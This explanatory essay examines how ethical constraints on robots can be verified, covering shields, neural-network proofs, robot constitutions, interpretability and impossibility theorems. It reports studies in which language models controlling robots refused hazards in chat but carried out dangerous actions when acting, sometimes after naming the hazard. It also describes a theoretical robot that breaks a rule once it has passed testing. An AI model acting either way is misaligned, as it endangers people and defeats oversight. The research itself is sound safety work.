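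A chain works only if every link works, so if each of three links fails on at most 1 per cent of trips, the chain fails on at most 3 per cent, whether or not the failures are related. The chain also can't be more reliable than its weakest link. Even if all 47 of the rover's trips count as successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on navigation's failure rate is about 6 per cent, or one trip in 16, and a perfect proof about the agent would not lower it.

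Combining several kinds of evidence about the same component is harder. Suppose testing and a proof would each miss a certain kind of fault one time in ten. Together they would miss it one time in a hundred, but only if their misses are independent. If both rely on a requirement that sets the alarm at one metre when it should be at two, both will miss the error.

Proofs also have no obvious failure rate. The main doubt about the proof about the agent is whether the model matches the robot, and nobody has counted how often such models are wrong. Any percentage for such errors would be an expert's guess, and multiplying it by a measured failure rate would make the result look more precise than it is.

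A more useful record would list the evidence for each link: a proof covering all inputs in the agent's model, tests of the camera in daylight, and measurements of the brakes on dry floors. An inspector would know from this list to test the robot at night and on a wet floor, but could not learn that from a single figure of 97 per cent.

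## What can be verified when a learned model drives the robot?

A list of evidence for each component of a robot's software is useful only if the components are separate. In many newer robots, one neural network handles belief, decision and planning. This network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. It is a learned controller, meaning its behaviour comes from training and not from written rules.

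### From pixels to movement

Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* uses the example of π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025 for anyone to download. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model cuts each camera image into patches and turns the patches, the words of the instruction and the state of the robot into lists of numbers.
2. Many layers of arithmetic combine these lists, so that the numbers for the word "cup" can affect the numbers for the patch that shows a cup.
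3. A second network, the "action expert", reads the results. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new images and starts again.

Anyone could read the line about the fridge door in the Care-O-bot's database, but π0.5 has no such line. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) puts the model's size at about three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If π0.5 had learned to stay out of the bedroom while someone was dressing, that behaviour would be spread across many of those numbers rather than written down by an engineer.

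Companies already use these models. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nomagic runs a VLA in working warehouses, and that the company says it has halved the human interventions caused by its robots there. According to InfoCity's *Xiaomi elektromobil zavodunda humanoid robotları işə saldı* (2026), a humanoid robot in Xiaomi's car factory uses a VLA with about 4.7 billion parameters to fit screws, and reached 90.2 per cent accuracy over three hours. Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree and Nvidia as other users of the design.

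Homes are harder environments for robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds.

### Proving a limit on a network's output

Nobody has to understand a network to prove something about it. Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a robot arm that hands someone a cup, and the constraint is that the arm never moves faster than 0.6 metres per second. The input t is the time since the handover began, from 0 to 2 seconds. The network has two hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

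h₁ = max(0, t − 1)

h₂ = max(0, t − 1.5)

speed = h₁ − 2h₂

The arm waits for one second, speeds up to 0.5 metres per second and comes to rest at two seconds. A person can see this from a graph, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs. Verification tools instead calculate limits on each layer's outputs from the limits on the previous layer's outputs, a method called bound propagation.

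1. **Use ranges.** The value of h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The highest speed these ranges allow is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This limit is too loose because it combines the value of h₁ at two seconds with the value of h₂ at an earlier time.
2. **Use straight lines.** The tool can keep track of how both neurons depend on t. In this range, h₁ is never more than t/2, and h₂ is never less than 0.25(t − 1.5). The speed is therefore at most t/2 − 0.5(t − 1.5) = 0.75.
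3. **Split into cases.** That is still above 0.6, so the tool splits the problem at t = 1, where the first neuron switches on. Before then, both neurons output zero and the arm is still. Afterwards, h₁ is exactly t − 1, and h₂ is at least 0.5(t − 1.5), so the speed is at most (t − 1) − (t − 1.5) = 0.5.

The constraint holds in both cases, so it holds at all of the infinitely many moments between 0 and 2 seconds. But each neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. A good tool therefore has to find lines tight enough to avoid most of the splits.

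Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined bound propagation with this kind of splitting. The problems included:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a given region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules linking the aircraft's situation to the advice to turn |
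| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Estimator of a machine part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within limits, or moves in the right direction as the inputs change |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if some or all pixels change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

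The benchmark's vision transformers are the most relevant to robots, because VLAs are also transformers. They were deliberately shrunk to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. π0.5 has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the larger one. A proof about π0.5 would also have to cover every set of random numbers the action expert might start from, and every pass in which it refines them.

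The tools can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it for its developers over two months. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. It would then be unimportant who wrote a tool, and most of its bugs would be unimportant too.

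Even a perfect verification tool would need a property to prove, and nobody can describe "a person is dressing" as a range of pixel values. Most of the image verification problems therefore concern small changes to a single image. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

One way around this is to add a second network that generates the controller's camera images. In one benchmark, where an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway, this network generates each image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. The controller steers by that image. A property can then refer to metres and degrees, but the proof covers only scenes that the second network can generate.

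This approach requires very little transparency inside the network, because the analyst needs the weights but does not have to interpret them. The people who write the constraint must understand what the inputs and outputs represent, which is easier for a small component than for a whole VLA. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. Engineers verified both the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the control loop around them.

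### Putting a shield around the controller

If the network is too large to verify, engineers can verify a small component that blocks or replaces the network's actions. Alshiekh and colleagues described such "shields" for learned controllers in 2018. Like the ethical governor, a shield sits between the proposed actions and the hardware, but its designers work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation.

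They start with a temporal-logic rule of the form □¬bad and a finite model of the world. The model lists, for each state and each action, every state that might come next. If the rule depends on the past, as in "never enter without knocking", the state also records whether the robot has knocked. The construction then repeats one step:

W₀ = all states in which nothing bad has happened

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which some action keeps every possible next state inside Wₖ

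When the set stops shrinking, the remaining states form the safe set W. The shield permits an action only if every state that might follow lies in W. If the controller proposes any other action, the shield substitutes a permitted one. Every state in W has at least one permitted action by construction, so a robot that starts in W stays in it, whatever the controller proposes.

The repetition matters because a violation can become unavoidable before the robot has broken any rule. A household robot driving at half a metre per second needs 12.5 centimetres to brake. If it is still moving at that speed five centimetres from the limit, no action can stop it in time, so the construction removes that state. The title of *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on VLAs that cites Alshiekh and colleagues, expresses the same concern.

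The four-state bedroom model shows how much the shield's restrictions depend on the model of the world. The only bad state is D, with the robot in the bedroom while the person is dressing. The robot can always avoid D by staying in the hall or returning to it from the bedroom, so W contains the other three states. But any entry to the bedroom might lead to D, so the shield blocks every entry, and the robot can never bring anything to the bedroom.

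The shield lets the robot enter after an answer if the designers assume, as before, that nobody who says "come in" will start dressing until the robot has left. A cautious model makes the robot less useful, but the guarantee does not hold if the model is careless.

For distances and speeds, roboticists often use a continuous version called a control barrier function. Let m be the robot's distance from a person minus the one metre it must keep. The filter might require that m never shrink by more than its own value per second. When m is half a metre, the robot may approach at up to half a metre per second, and when m is ten centimetres, at up to ten centimetres per second. If the VLA's command breaks this limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command that respects the limit.

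*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a filter of this kind to existing VLAs without retraining them. The filter must distinguish the object the robot is reaching for from the ones to avoid, and it identifies the target from the VLA's own attention. This avoids running a second large vision model, but it makes the verified filter depend on information from the model it is supposed to guard. If the VLA attended to the wrong object, the filter could apply its formula correctly to the wrong obstacles.

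*Your Model Already Knows* deals with collisions, which can be checked from positions alone, whereas checking privacy rules requires information about what people are doing. The 2026 survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* concludes that without explicit models of the world, the support for filters is mostly empirical and absolute guarantees remain hard to establish.

The vision-language-action (VLA) model can stay opaque, but people must be able to inspect the rule, the world model and the shield. They must also be able to check the facts the shield receives, which in practice usually come from another neural network.

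### Checking what a language model writes

Some robots divide the work between two learned models, and people can read what passes between them. In Google DeepMind's version, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people and plans the steps, and a VLA turns each step into movement (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Developers declare the VLA as a tool, which the reasoning model then calls (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

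A program could check such calls before the robot moves. Suppose the plan is to pick up a tube and place it in the laboratory's reagent fridge. The checker needs a description of what each command changes, a record of what the tube contains and a rule that nothing infectious may go into that fridge. It updates the tube's location after each command and rejects the plan if it breaks the rule. Behaviour trees are just as suitable for checking, because a tree has the same meaning whether an engineer or a language model wrote it.

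Plans written by a learned model are not safe enough to run unchecked. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six leading models on eleven tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made following it dangerous. In one task, a person asks the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold into the fridge, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. In one setting, the models had to write the whole plan as robot commands before anything moved. Of 660 such plans, 210 (32 per cent) included the dangerous action, sometimes after the model had refused and the operator had pushed back. When Alt asked the same models in chat what an imagined robot should do, the figure was 14 per cent.

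Alt's method of scoring the simulated robot also shows what a checker would need. Each object carried tags, such as the substance in a beaker, and the tags moved when the robot poured one beaker into another. Hand-written conditions for each task detected dangerous states. Conditions like these could reject a bad plan before the robot carries it out, but Alt wrote them with the eleven hazards already in mind. A checker can miss hazards that its rules don't cover. For example, without a rule about flames and fabric, it would approve a plan to light a candle under a curtain.

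Language models can also write the rules, which introduces translation errors. Take the instruction "Don't come into the bedroom while I'm dressing". Two plausible translations are:

- □(dressing → ¬enter)
- □(dressing → ¬in bedroom)

The two formulas differ if the robot is already in the room when the person starts to dress. The first allows the robot to stay and watch, while the second requires it to be out of the room at that moment, which no robot can guarantee. Someone has to catch the error by reading the formula or looking at an example of what it allows.

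Even if a model translated 95 per cent of rules correctly, a set of 20 rules would be entirely correct only 36 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. *From Words to Safety* (2025) limits the kinds of mistakes a language model can make by having it fill in predefined templates, which a safety filter then enforces as the robot drives. The model can still choose the wrong template or object, but it can only produce constraints that the filter can process.

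A proof about the order of steps in a plan also helps only if the robot finishes each step before starting the next. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 was 57.4 per cent accurate at sorting video frames into five levels of progress, from just started to nearly done. It was 91.3 per cent accurate at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

The model that writes the plan can therefore be a black box, but the plan, the rules and the stated effect of each command have to be open to inspection. The vision-language-action (VLA) model also has to carry out each command as described, and currently only tests can provide evidence that it does.

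### Constitutions and safety training

Another option is to give the model rules in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind put such a list of rules, which they call a "robot constitution", at the start of the model's prompt. They also built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise undesirable instructions.

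The picture questions started from ordinary scenes in homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table or a small child beside the robot, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. People labelled 1,140 of the test instructions as desirable or undesirable.

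With the best generated constitution, agreement with the human labels was 84.3 per cent. Automatic amendments, which mostly made the rules more general, raised agreement for another constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. When asked about leaving a kitchen with the stove on, a model named the rule this would break and suggested turning off the stove first.

A constitution is easy to read and change, and Sermanet and colleagues argue that this makes it ideal for governing robots. This is an advantage for validation, but a rule such as "I should identify and address potential hazards" has no exact meaning, so nobody can prove that a robot obeys it. The model's interpretation of the rule is also hidden in its weights.

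The 84.3 per cent is an average over a sample of questions, so it is statistical evidence, not proof. The robot could fail every time in some situation that the sample missed. The figure also isn't an accident rate, because the questions were designed to be difficult and the answers were words rather than actions.

Training has the same limitation. *SafeVLA* (2025) uses constrained learning, which usually maximises a robot's expected reward while keeping its expected harm, such as the damage it does, below a limit. Because both are averages, a robot can meet the limit and still do harm every time a rare situation occurs. *Your Model Already Knows* similarly criticises safety training for often treating safety as a soft objective and offering few formal guarantees.

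Costantini's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* describes a "restraining bolt" that trains a learner to obey rules in temporal logic. These rules have exact meanings, but the trained controller still has to be checked against them. Costantini adds that checks before deployment are not enough for an agent that keeps learning, and proposes that such agents also check themselves as they run.

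### Polite in chat, obedient in the kitchen

Averages from one setting may not carry over to another. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in a pot of water. They changed only how the model took part:

| What the model had to do | Refusals |
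|---|---|
| Explain the steps to a user | 73% |
| Describe its plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for the robot | 25% |
| Watch through cameras and direct the gripper | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Watch through cameras and set the joint angles | 19% |

The list of objects made no difference, so poor vision alone does not explain why the models failed to refuse. On a real two-armed robot, models that directed the gripper refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused no requests on the robot after refusing every request in text. In 174 runs where models agreed to heat the can, none mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models cited these hazards in text.

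Alt's results vary more between models. The rate of dangerous actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent when models controlled a simulated arm, but all of the increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues tested only closed models, and all of them refused less often on the robot.

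The difference may come from the set-ups. Alt's models could consult laboratory records, speak to the operator and call named skills such as "pick" and "pour". In most of Sun and colleagues' robot trials, the model had to steer a gripper by sight, which gave it more to handle besides safety. That can't be the full explanation, because refusals also collapsed when models only had to write a program. A regulator who receives a refusal rate should ask which model it came from and what that model was controlling.

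In 73 per cent of the dangerous episodes in Alt's study, the model flagged the hazard and then went ahead. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising harm and avoiding it. A model controlling a cheap robot arm attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls to the robot. When the researchers asked it separately, it named the harm every time. They therefore propose asking such a question before the robot acts. This check resembles an ethical layer, but it relies on a learned model, so its reliability has to be measured.

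Google DeepMind limits the claims it makes from its own measurements. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model to date and says it can stop a robot when someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this ability in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including health care and transport.

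This kind of evidence requires only the constitution and the test questions to be transparent. The robot can be entirely opaque, but because the evidence doesn't include how the robot works internally, it provides little information about untested situations.

### Reading the robot's mind

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside the network. Grant and colleagues tested whether five VLAs follow instructions and recognise objects, or replay movements towards remembered places. They recorded π0.5's internal activations during one task, then wrote them into the model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task.

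The effect was much weaker in two of the other models, at 52 and 57 per cent, but a physical arm behaved like π0.5. When the researchers moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the recorded numbers, the arm went to the object's old place in all 50 runs. It closed its hand on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. This helps explain an everyday failure in which a trained model put a can of soup on the floor after someone moved the basket five centimetres.

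Grant and colleagues also found that four of the five models relied less on instructions than on images whenever the scene alone revealed the goal. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 per cent of the time without an instruction and 99 per cent with one. Telling a robot what not to do may therefore be an unreliable way to control it. For example, "Wait until I've finished dressing" might have little effect on a robot that has carried laundry into that bedroom many times. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines where in π0.5 and another VLA changes to the wording take effect.

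Engineers can sometimes use what they find inside a model to change its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this by adjusting the internal numbers of VLAs, without retraining, in simulation and on a real arm. Grant and colleagues report that this altered the robot's speed and how high it lifted things. An engineer might use this method to slow a robot near people, but it would not guarantee a maximum speed, and a filter on the motor commands would be far easier to verify.

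To find what a model represents, Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a small set of active features. They identified 79 concepts, all related to motion, objects and space. However, the re-expressed version can match the original numbers closely and still omit information the model needs. In one test, they averaged π0.5's numbers over the steps of a movement before re-expressing them. The result captured more than 95 per cent of the variation, but when they put it back into the model, the model's success rate fell from 90 to 3 per cent.

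If researchers found a reliable feature for "someone is dressing", a shield could read it the way a BDI agent reads a belief. A proof about the household robot could then start from that one transparent fact, even though the rest of the network would remain opaque. Researchers would still have to test how often the feature is right, including on people who dress in the dark, behind a wardrobe door or in a coat.

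## Is an analysable architecture necessary for verification?

Engineers can use shields and proofs about neural networks to verify a constraint on a robot whose software is mostly opaque, which suggests that an analysable architecture may not be necessary. But some computer scientists have proved that no method can verify the ethical conduct of all robots. If verification were also impossible for each individual robot, no architecture would make it possible.

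### The villain's railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine a villain who claims to have repented. She has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot must keep her in custody unless the software is safe, meaning that no sequence of input signals ever makes it send a trolley onto a track where people are working. The robot has the complete source code and unlimited time, but no program for the robot can give the right answer for every piece of switch software she might have written.

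The reason is the halting problem. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The villain can build this problem into the switch. When her software receives a signal n characters long, it runs roughly the first n steps of another program. If that program stops within those steps, the switch sends the trolley towards the workers. Each run is short, so she can truthfully promise that her software always finishes quickly. But if the other program ever stops, a long enough signal will injure someone, and the robot has no general way to find out whether that program stops.

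Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. However, the theorem is about programs that take an input and compute a result, whereas a robot keeps sensing and acting until someone turns it off.

### An observer with full access

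Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) therefore worked out a version for robots in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. Their observer knows a robot's program and can monitor everything it does. The robots repeat a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and every cycle finishes. Programmers may combine parts of different programs, and the robots don't learn. They ask whether the observer can always tell if a robot will obey a given rule.

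Their first result concerns robots with unlimited memory. Suppose a household robot follows a rule never to enter the bedroom while someone is dressing, but also runs 100 steps of another program in each cycle. If that program ever stops, the robot starts to ignore the rule. The robot therefore obeys the rule forever if and only if the other program never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given robot always obeys the rule would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

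For example, the background program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To certify the robot, someone would have to prove the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026, so nobody could have certified the robot before then.

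Real robots have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann proved a second result that doesn't use the halting problem. Here the observer has a checker that predicts whether one robot's message to another will comply with the rule. In household terms, one robot is waiting at the bedroom door while someone dresses, and a second robot can tell it either "wait", which complies, or "go in", which does not. The second robot's program works like this:

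1. It reads the program of the robot at the door.
2. It asks the checker whether a robot running that program would send a compliant message to a robot like itself.
3. If the answer is yes, it sends "go in". If the answer is no, it sends "wait".

Now let both robots run this program. The checker's question in step 2 is then about the very message that the second robot is going to send. If the checker answers yes, the robot breaks the rule, and if it answers no, the robot obeys it. The checker is wrong either way. (This requires the message to depend only on the robot at the door and its situation, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume this for a list of exceptional situations.)

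The result covers any deterministic checker, whether or not it runs an algorithm, because the robot needs only the checker's answer. But the robot must be able to consult the checker. For robots with limited memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann rule out only checkers that are practical at the scale of a robot. The result does not apply to a regulator's checker that fills a data centre and that no robot can call.

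Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, add a result about testers, who put a robot through trials of their choice and then give a verdict on whether it obeys a rule. A robot that learns the verdict can make it wrong by breaking the rule if it has passed and obeying it if it has failed.

### A theorem about every program

These theorems rule out a checker that is right about all robots, but not a proof about a particular robot or a checker that handles every robot of some limited kind. The villain's software is hard to judge because she was free to write anything, and she could make it easier to judge by writing something simpler.

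Englert and colleagues recommend that the makers of intelligent machines submit a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof always takes a finite time, whereas a search for one may never end. Some safe software will have no proof in whatever logic the authority accepts. If all safe software had one, the robot could search through every possible proof and every possible signal in parallel until it found a proof of safety or a dangerous signal. That would settle every case, which is impossible. The manufacturer therefore has to design software that can be proved safe in that logic.

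Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann reach a similar conclusion and advise limiting which programs robots may run. They also suggest avoiding the need to know any non-trivial property of a program. One way is to remove the robot's ability to break the rule. For example, a robot with no camera can't photograph anyone, whatever its program does.

A finite-state controller shows what a limit on programs achieves. This one must never enter the bedroom unless someone has answered its knock:

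| Current state | Next state if someone answers | Next state if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall | Has knocked | Has knocked |
| Has knocked | Has permission | In the hall |
| Has permission | In the bedroom | In the bedroom |
| In the bedroom | In the hall | In the hall |

The table has eight entries, and a checker can read them all. The robot can enter the bedroom only from the "has permission" state, which it can reach only by getting an answer. If the robot can reach a state, it can do so without passing through any state twice, because any detour that returns to an earlier state is unnecessary. With N states, the checker therefore finds every reachable state within N − 1 steps (three here) and can stop. For an "eventually" property, it looks for a loop in which the good event never happens. It would find one here, since a robot that never gets an answer goes back and forth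 between knocking and waiting in the hall.

A robot with unlimited memory can enter a new state in every cycle forever, so the checker may never examine enough states to reach a verdict.

The limit on memory somewhat reduces expressive power. Take the rule that a robot must never photograph anyone who has ever asked it not to. A controller needs 2ᵏ states to record which of k people have objected, so it needs 1,024 for ten people. If an eleventh person objects, a controller of that size must either lose someone's objection, which breaks the rule, or stop taking photographs altogether, which keeps the rule but makes the robot less useful. A program with unlimited memory would not have to do either.

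In practice, little is lost because every real robot is already finite. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable when finite-state machines define both the robot's behaviour and the property. A decidable question can still be infeasible to answer, however. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. This state explosion, not the halting problem, stops most real proofs.

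*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that some explicit ethical machines cannot be full moral agents, because nobody can be certain that they will always reach a decision. A designer can remove that uncertainty by allowing only loops that always end, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann do in their model. A deadline with a default action would also work for verification, though the 2024 paper would not count falling back on an earlier plan as acting morally.

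### Do the theorems rule out ethical governors?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that their results exclude ethical governors. For a governor like Arkin's, this doesn't follow.

A governor can read a robot's message after it is produced, so it doesn't have to predict the message from the robot's program, as the impossible checker must. In the bedroom example, the governor only needs to replace any message other than "wait" with "wait". Whatever the contrary robot consults before proposing "go in", the robot at the door will still receive "wait".

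A governor of this kind needs a rule for judging the finished message or action, which is difficult for some constraints, but it never needs to solve the halting problem for the software that produced that output.

### Proofs that never look inside

Engineers can use the same idea to prove properties of a robot that contains an unexamined component. They put the guard in the model and replace the unexamined component with one that may output anything at any step. If □¬bad holds in that model, it holds for every program that could take the component's place. This is why shielding works for learned controllers. It also works for the robot with the background task, because the door stays locked when the other program stops and the robot heads for the bedroom.

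So not every part of a robot has to be analysable. But the proof still depends on the architecture, which must route every command through the guard and prevent other components from changing the guard's memory.

Verifying a network's inputs and outputs is a different sort of counterexample. The proof that a small network never moves a robot arm faster than 0.6 metres per second requires the network to be formally analysable, but not transparent.

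A proof can be checked even if people can't read it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times, no human could digest it, yet the organisation that develops Lean had checked it by the next day. People still have to read the statement at the end to know what the proof establishes.

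Statistical assurance requires neither transparency nor a formal model, since anyone can run trials on a robot without inspecting its internals. A regulator might reasonably accept a thousand trials without a violation as sufficient evidence for a robot that hands out towels.

Whether this counts against the thesis depends on what "verify" means. If it means gathering good evidence, trials are enough and no particular architecture is necessary, but trials are not enough if it means showing that M ⊨ φ. The difference matters in the extreme case of the robot that breaks the rule once it has passed, and in the more ordinary case of a manufacturer that updates the software a week after approval.

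### Which part has to be analysable?

The thesis can therefore be read weakly, as claiming that some part of the robot able to enforce the constraint must be analysable. The stronger claim that every part must be analysable is false.

A short argument supports the weak form. If none of the analysed parts can prevent a violation, then some behaviour of the other parts leads to one. A proof has to exclude that behaviour, which requires a fact about those other parts, and establishing that fact means analysing them to that extent.

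How much this demands varies a great deal with the constraint:

| Constraint | What has to be analysable |
|---|---|
| Never drive faster than 0.6 metres per second | A speed limiter on the motors |
| Never enter the bedroom while someone is dressing | The lock, given a sensor that detects dressing |
| Go to anyone who has fallen | The decision, the route planner and the motors, given a sensor that detects falls |
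| Never mislead the user | Nearly everything that affects what the robot says |

The first two constraints are prohibitions, which a small guard can enforce by vetoing actions. The third requires the robot to act, so a veto is not enough. The guard could contain its own rescue plan, but the designers would then have built an analysable rescue controller inside the opaque robot.

For the last constraint, the weak form requires almost as much as the strong one. A true sentence can mislead someone, depending on what they already believe, so a guard would have to interpret the conversation about as well as the component it guards. The explicit ethical agents that first motivated this research mostly face constraints like the last two. Researchers who say such agents need an analysable architecture are therefore closer to the truth than the bedroom lock example suggests.

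### Twenty person-years

A guard is also only as trustworthy as the computer it runs on. If a neural network on the same machine can overwrite the guard's memory, a proof about the guard guarantees little. The operating system's kernel is responsible for keeping programs apart, and the best-known verified kernel is seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about two lines of C per person per working day.

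The effort can be worthwhile. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a test in which the US defence research agency DARPA invited expert hackers to attack a helicopter's flight-control software built using formal methods. The hackers never gained control. But at two lines of code a day, almost nobody can afford to use formal methods this way, which has been a good practical reason to keep the ethical part of a robot small.

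Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change the economics of verification. A language model can write nonsense in a proof without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine once.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) provided large-scale evidence for this. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. As РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the compiled programs met them, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it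 repaired the program and proved the new version.

One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of around 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why testing had missed it. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

### What cheaper proofs change

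Most importantly, these libraries are ordinary software, written to decode images or parse files rather than to be easy to verify. Claude could still reason about them because the proofs concern RISC-V processor instructions, each of which has an exact definition. In that sense, any compiled program is formally analysable, however untidy its source code.

This weakens the case for special architectures. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the e-puck's consequence engine because their model checker could not handle the original. If proofs about machine code took little work, a team might leave a compiled controller as it is. Nobody would have to understand the code either, since a model could write the proof and a checker could verify it without a tidy explanation. The ethical component could also be larger than Fisher wanted, at least as far as the work of proof is concerned.

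Reducing the work a proof takes also helps after deployment. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that was still correct seven years after it was proved, but that the latest version of the prover could no longer verify. Ochem didn't have the several days needed to repair the proof, so he gave the job to an AI agent. Robots receive updates far more often than every seven years, and a proof that takes days of expert work to repair will soon be out of date.

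### What they leave

Each of Anthropic's proofs has a narrow scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 starting points for tests, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. РБК-Украина notes that the programs are also single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. They therefore avoid the message-order problems that affect robots running ROS 2.

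The property being verified matters even more. "The program does not crash" means the same for every library and requires no description of the outside world, but "the robot does not enter while someone is dressing" requires a model of the home, its sensors and the people in it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, says that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions.

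An Anthropic experiment suggests how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a Claude model looked for 21 known bugs, each violating a rule the software was supposed to follow. When the researchers supplied the rule, the model found all 21 by writing informal correctness proofs. When it had to infer the rule from the code, it found eight with the same method. The comparison is a little unfair, since knowing which rule a program breaks is a strong hint about where to look. Still, the gap could be wider for an ethical constraint, because a household robot's code may contain no trace of what its occupant considers private.

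AI can write specifications too. ScienceToStartup summarises a study in which Claude produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of a set of benchmark problems, although a stricter automatic comparison accepted only 81.3 per cent. Unlike benchmark problems, the bedroom rule has no reference answer, so someone still has to decide whether putting on a dressing gown counts as dressing.

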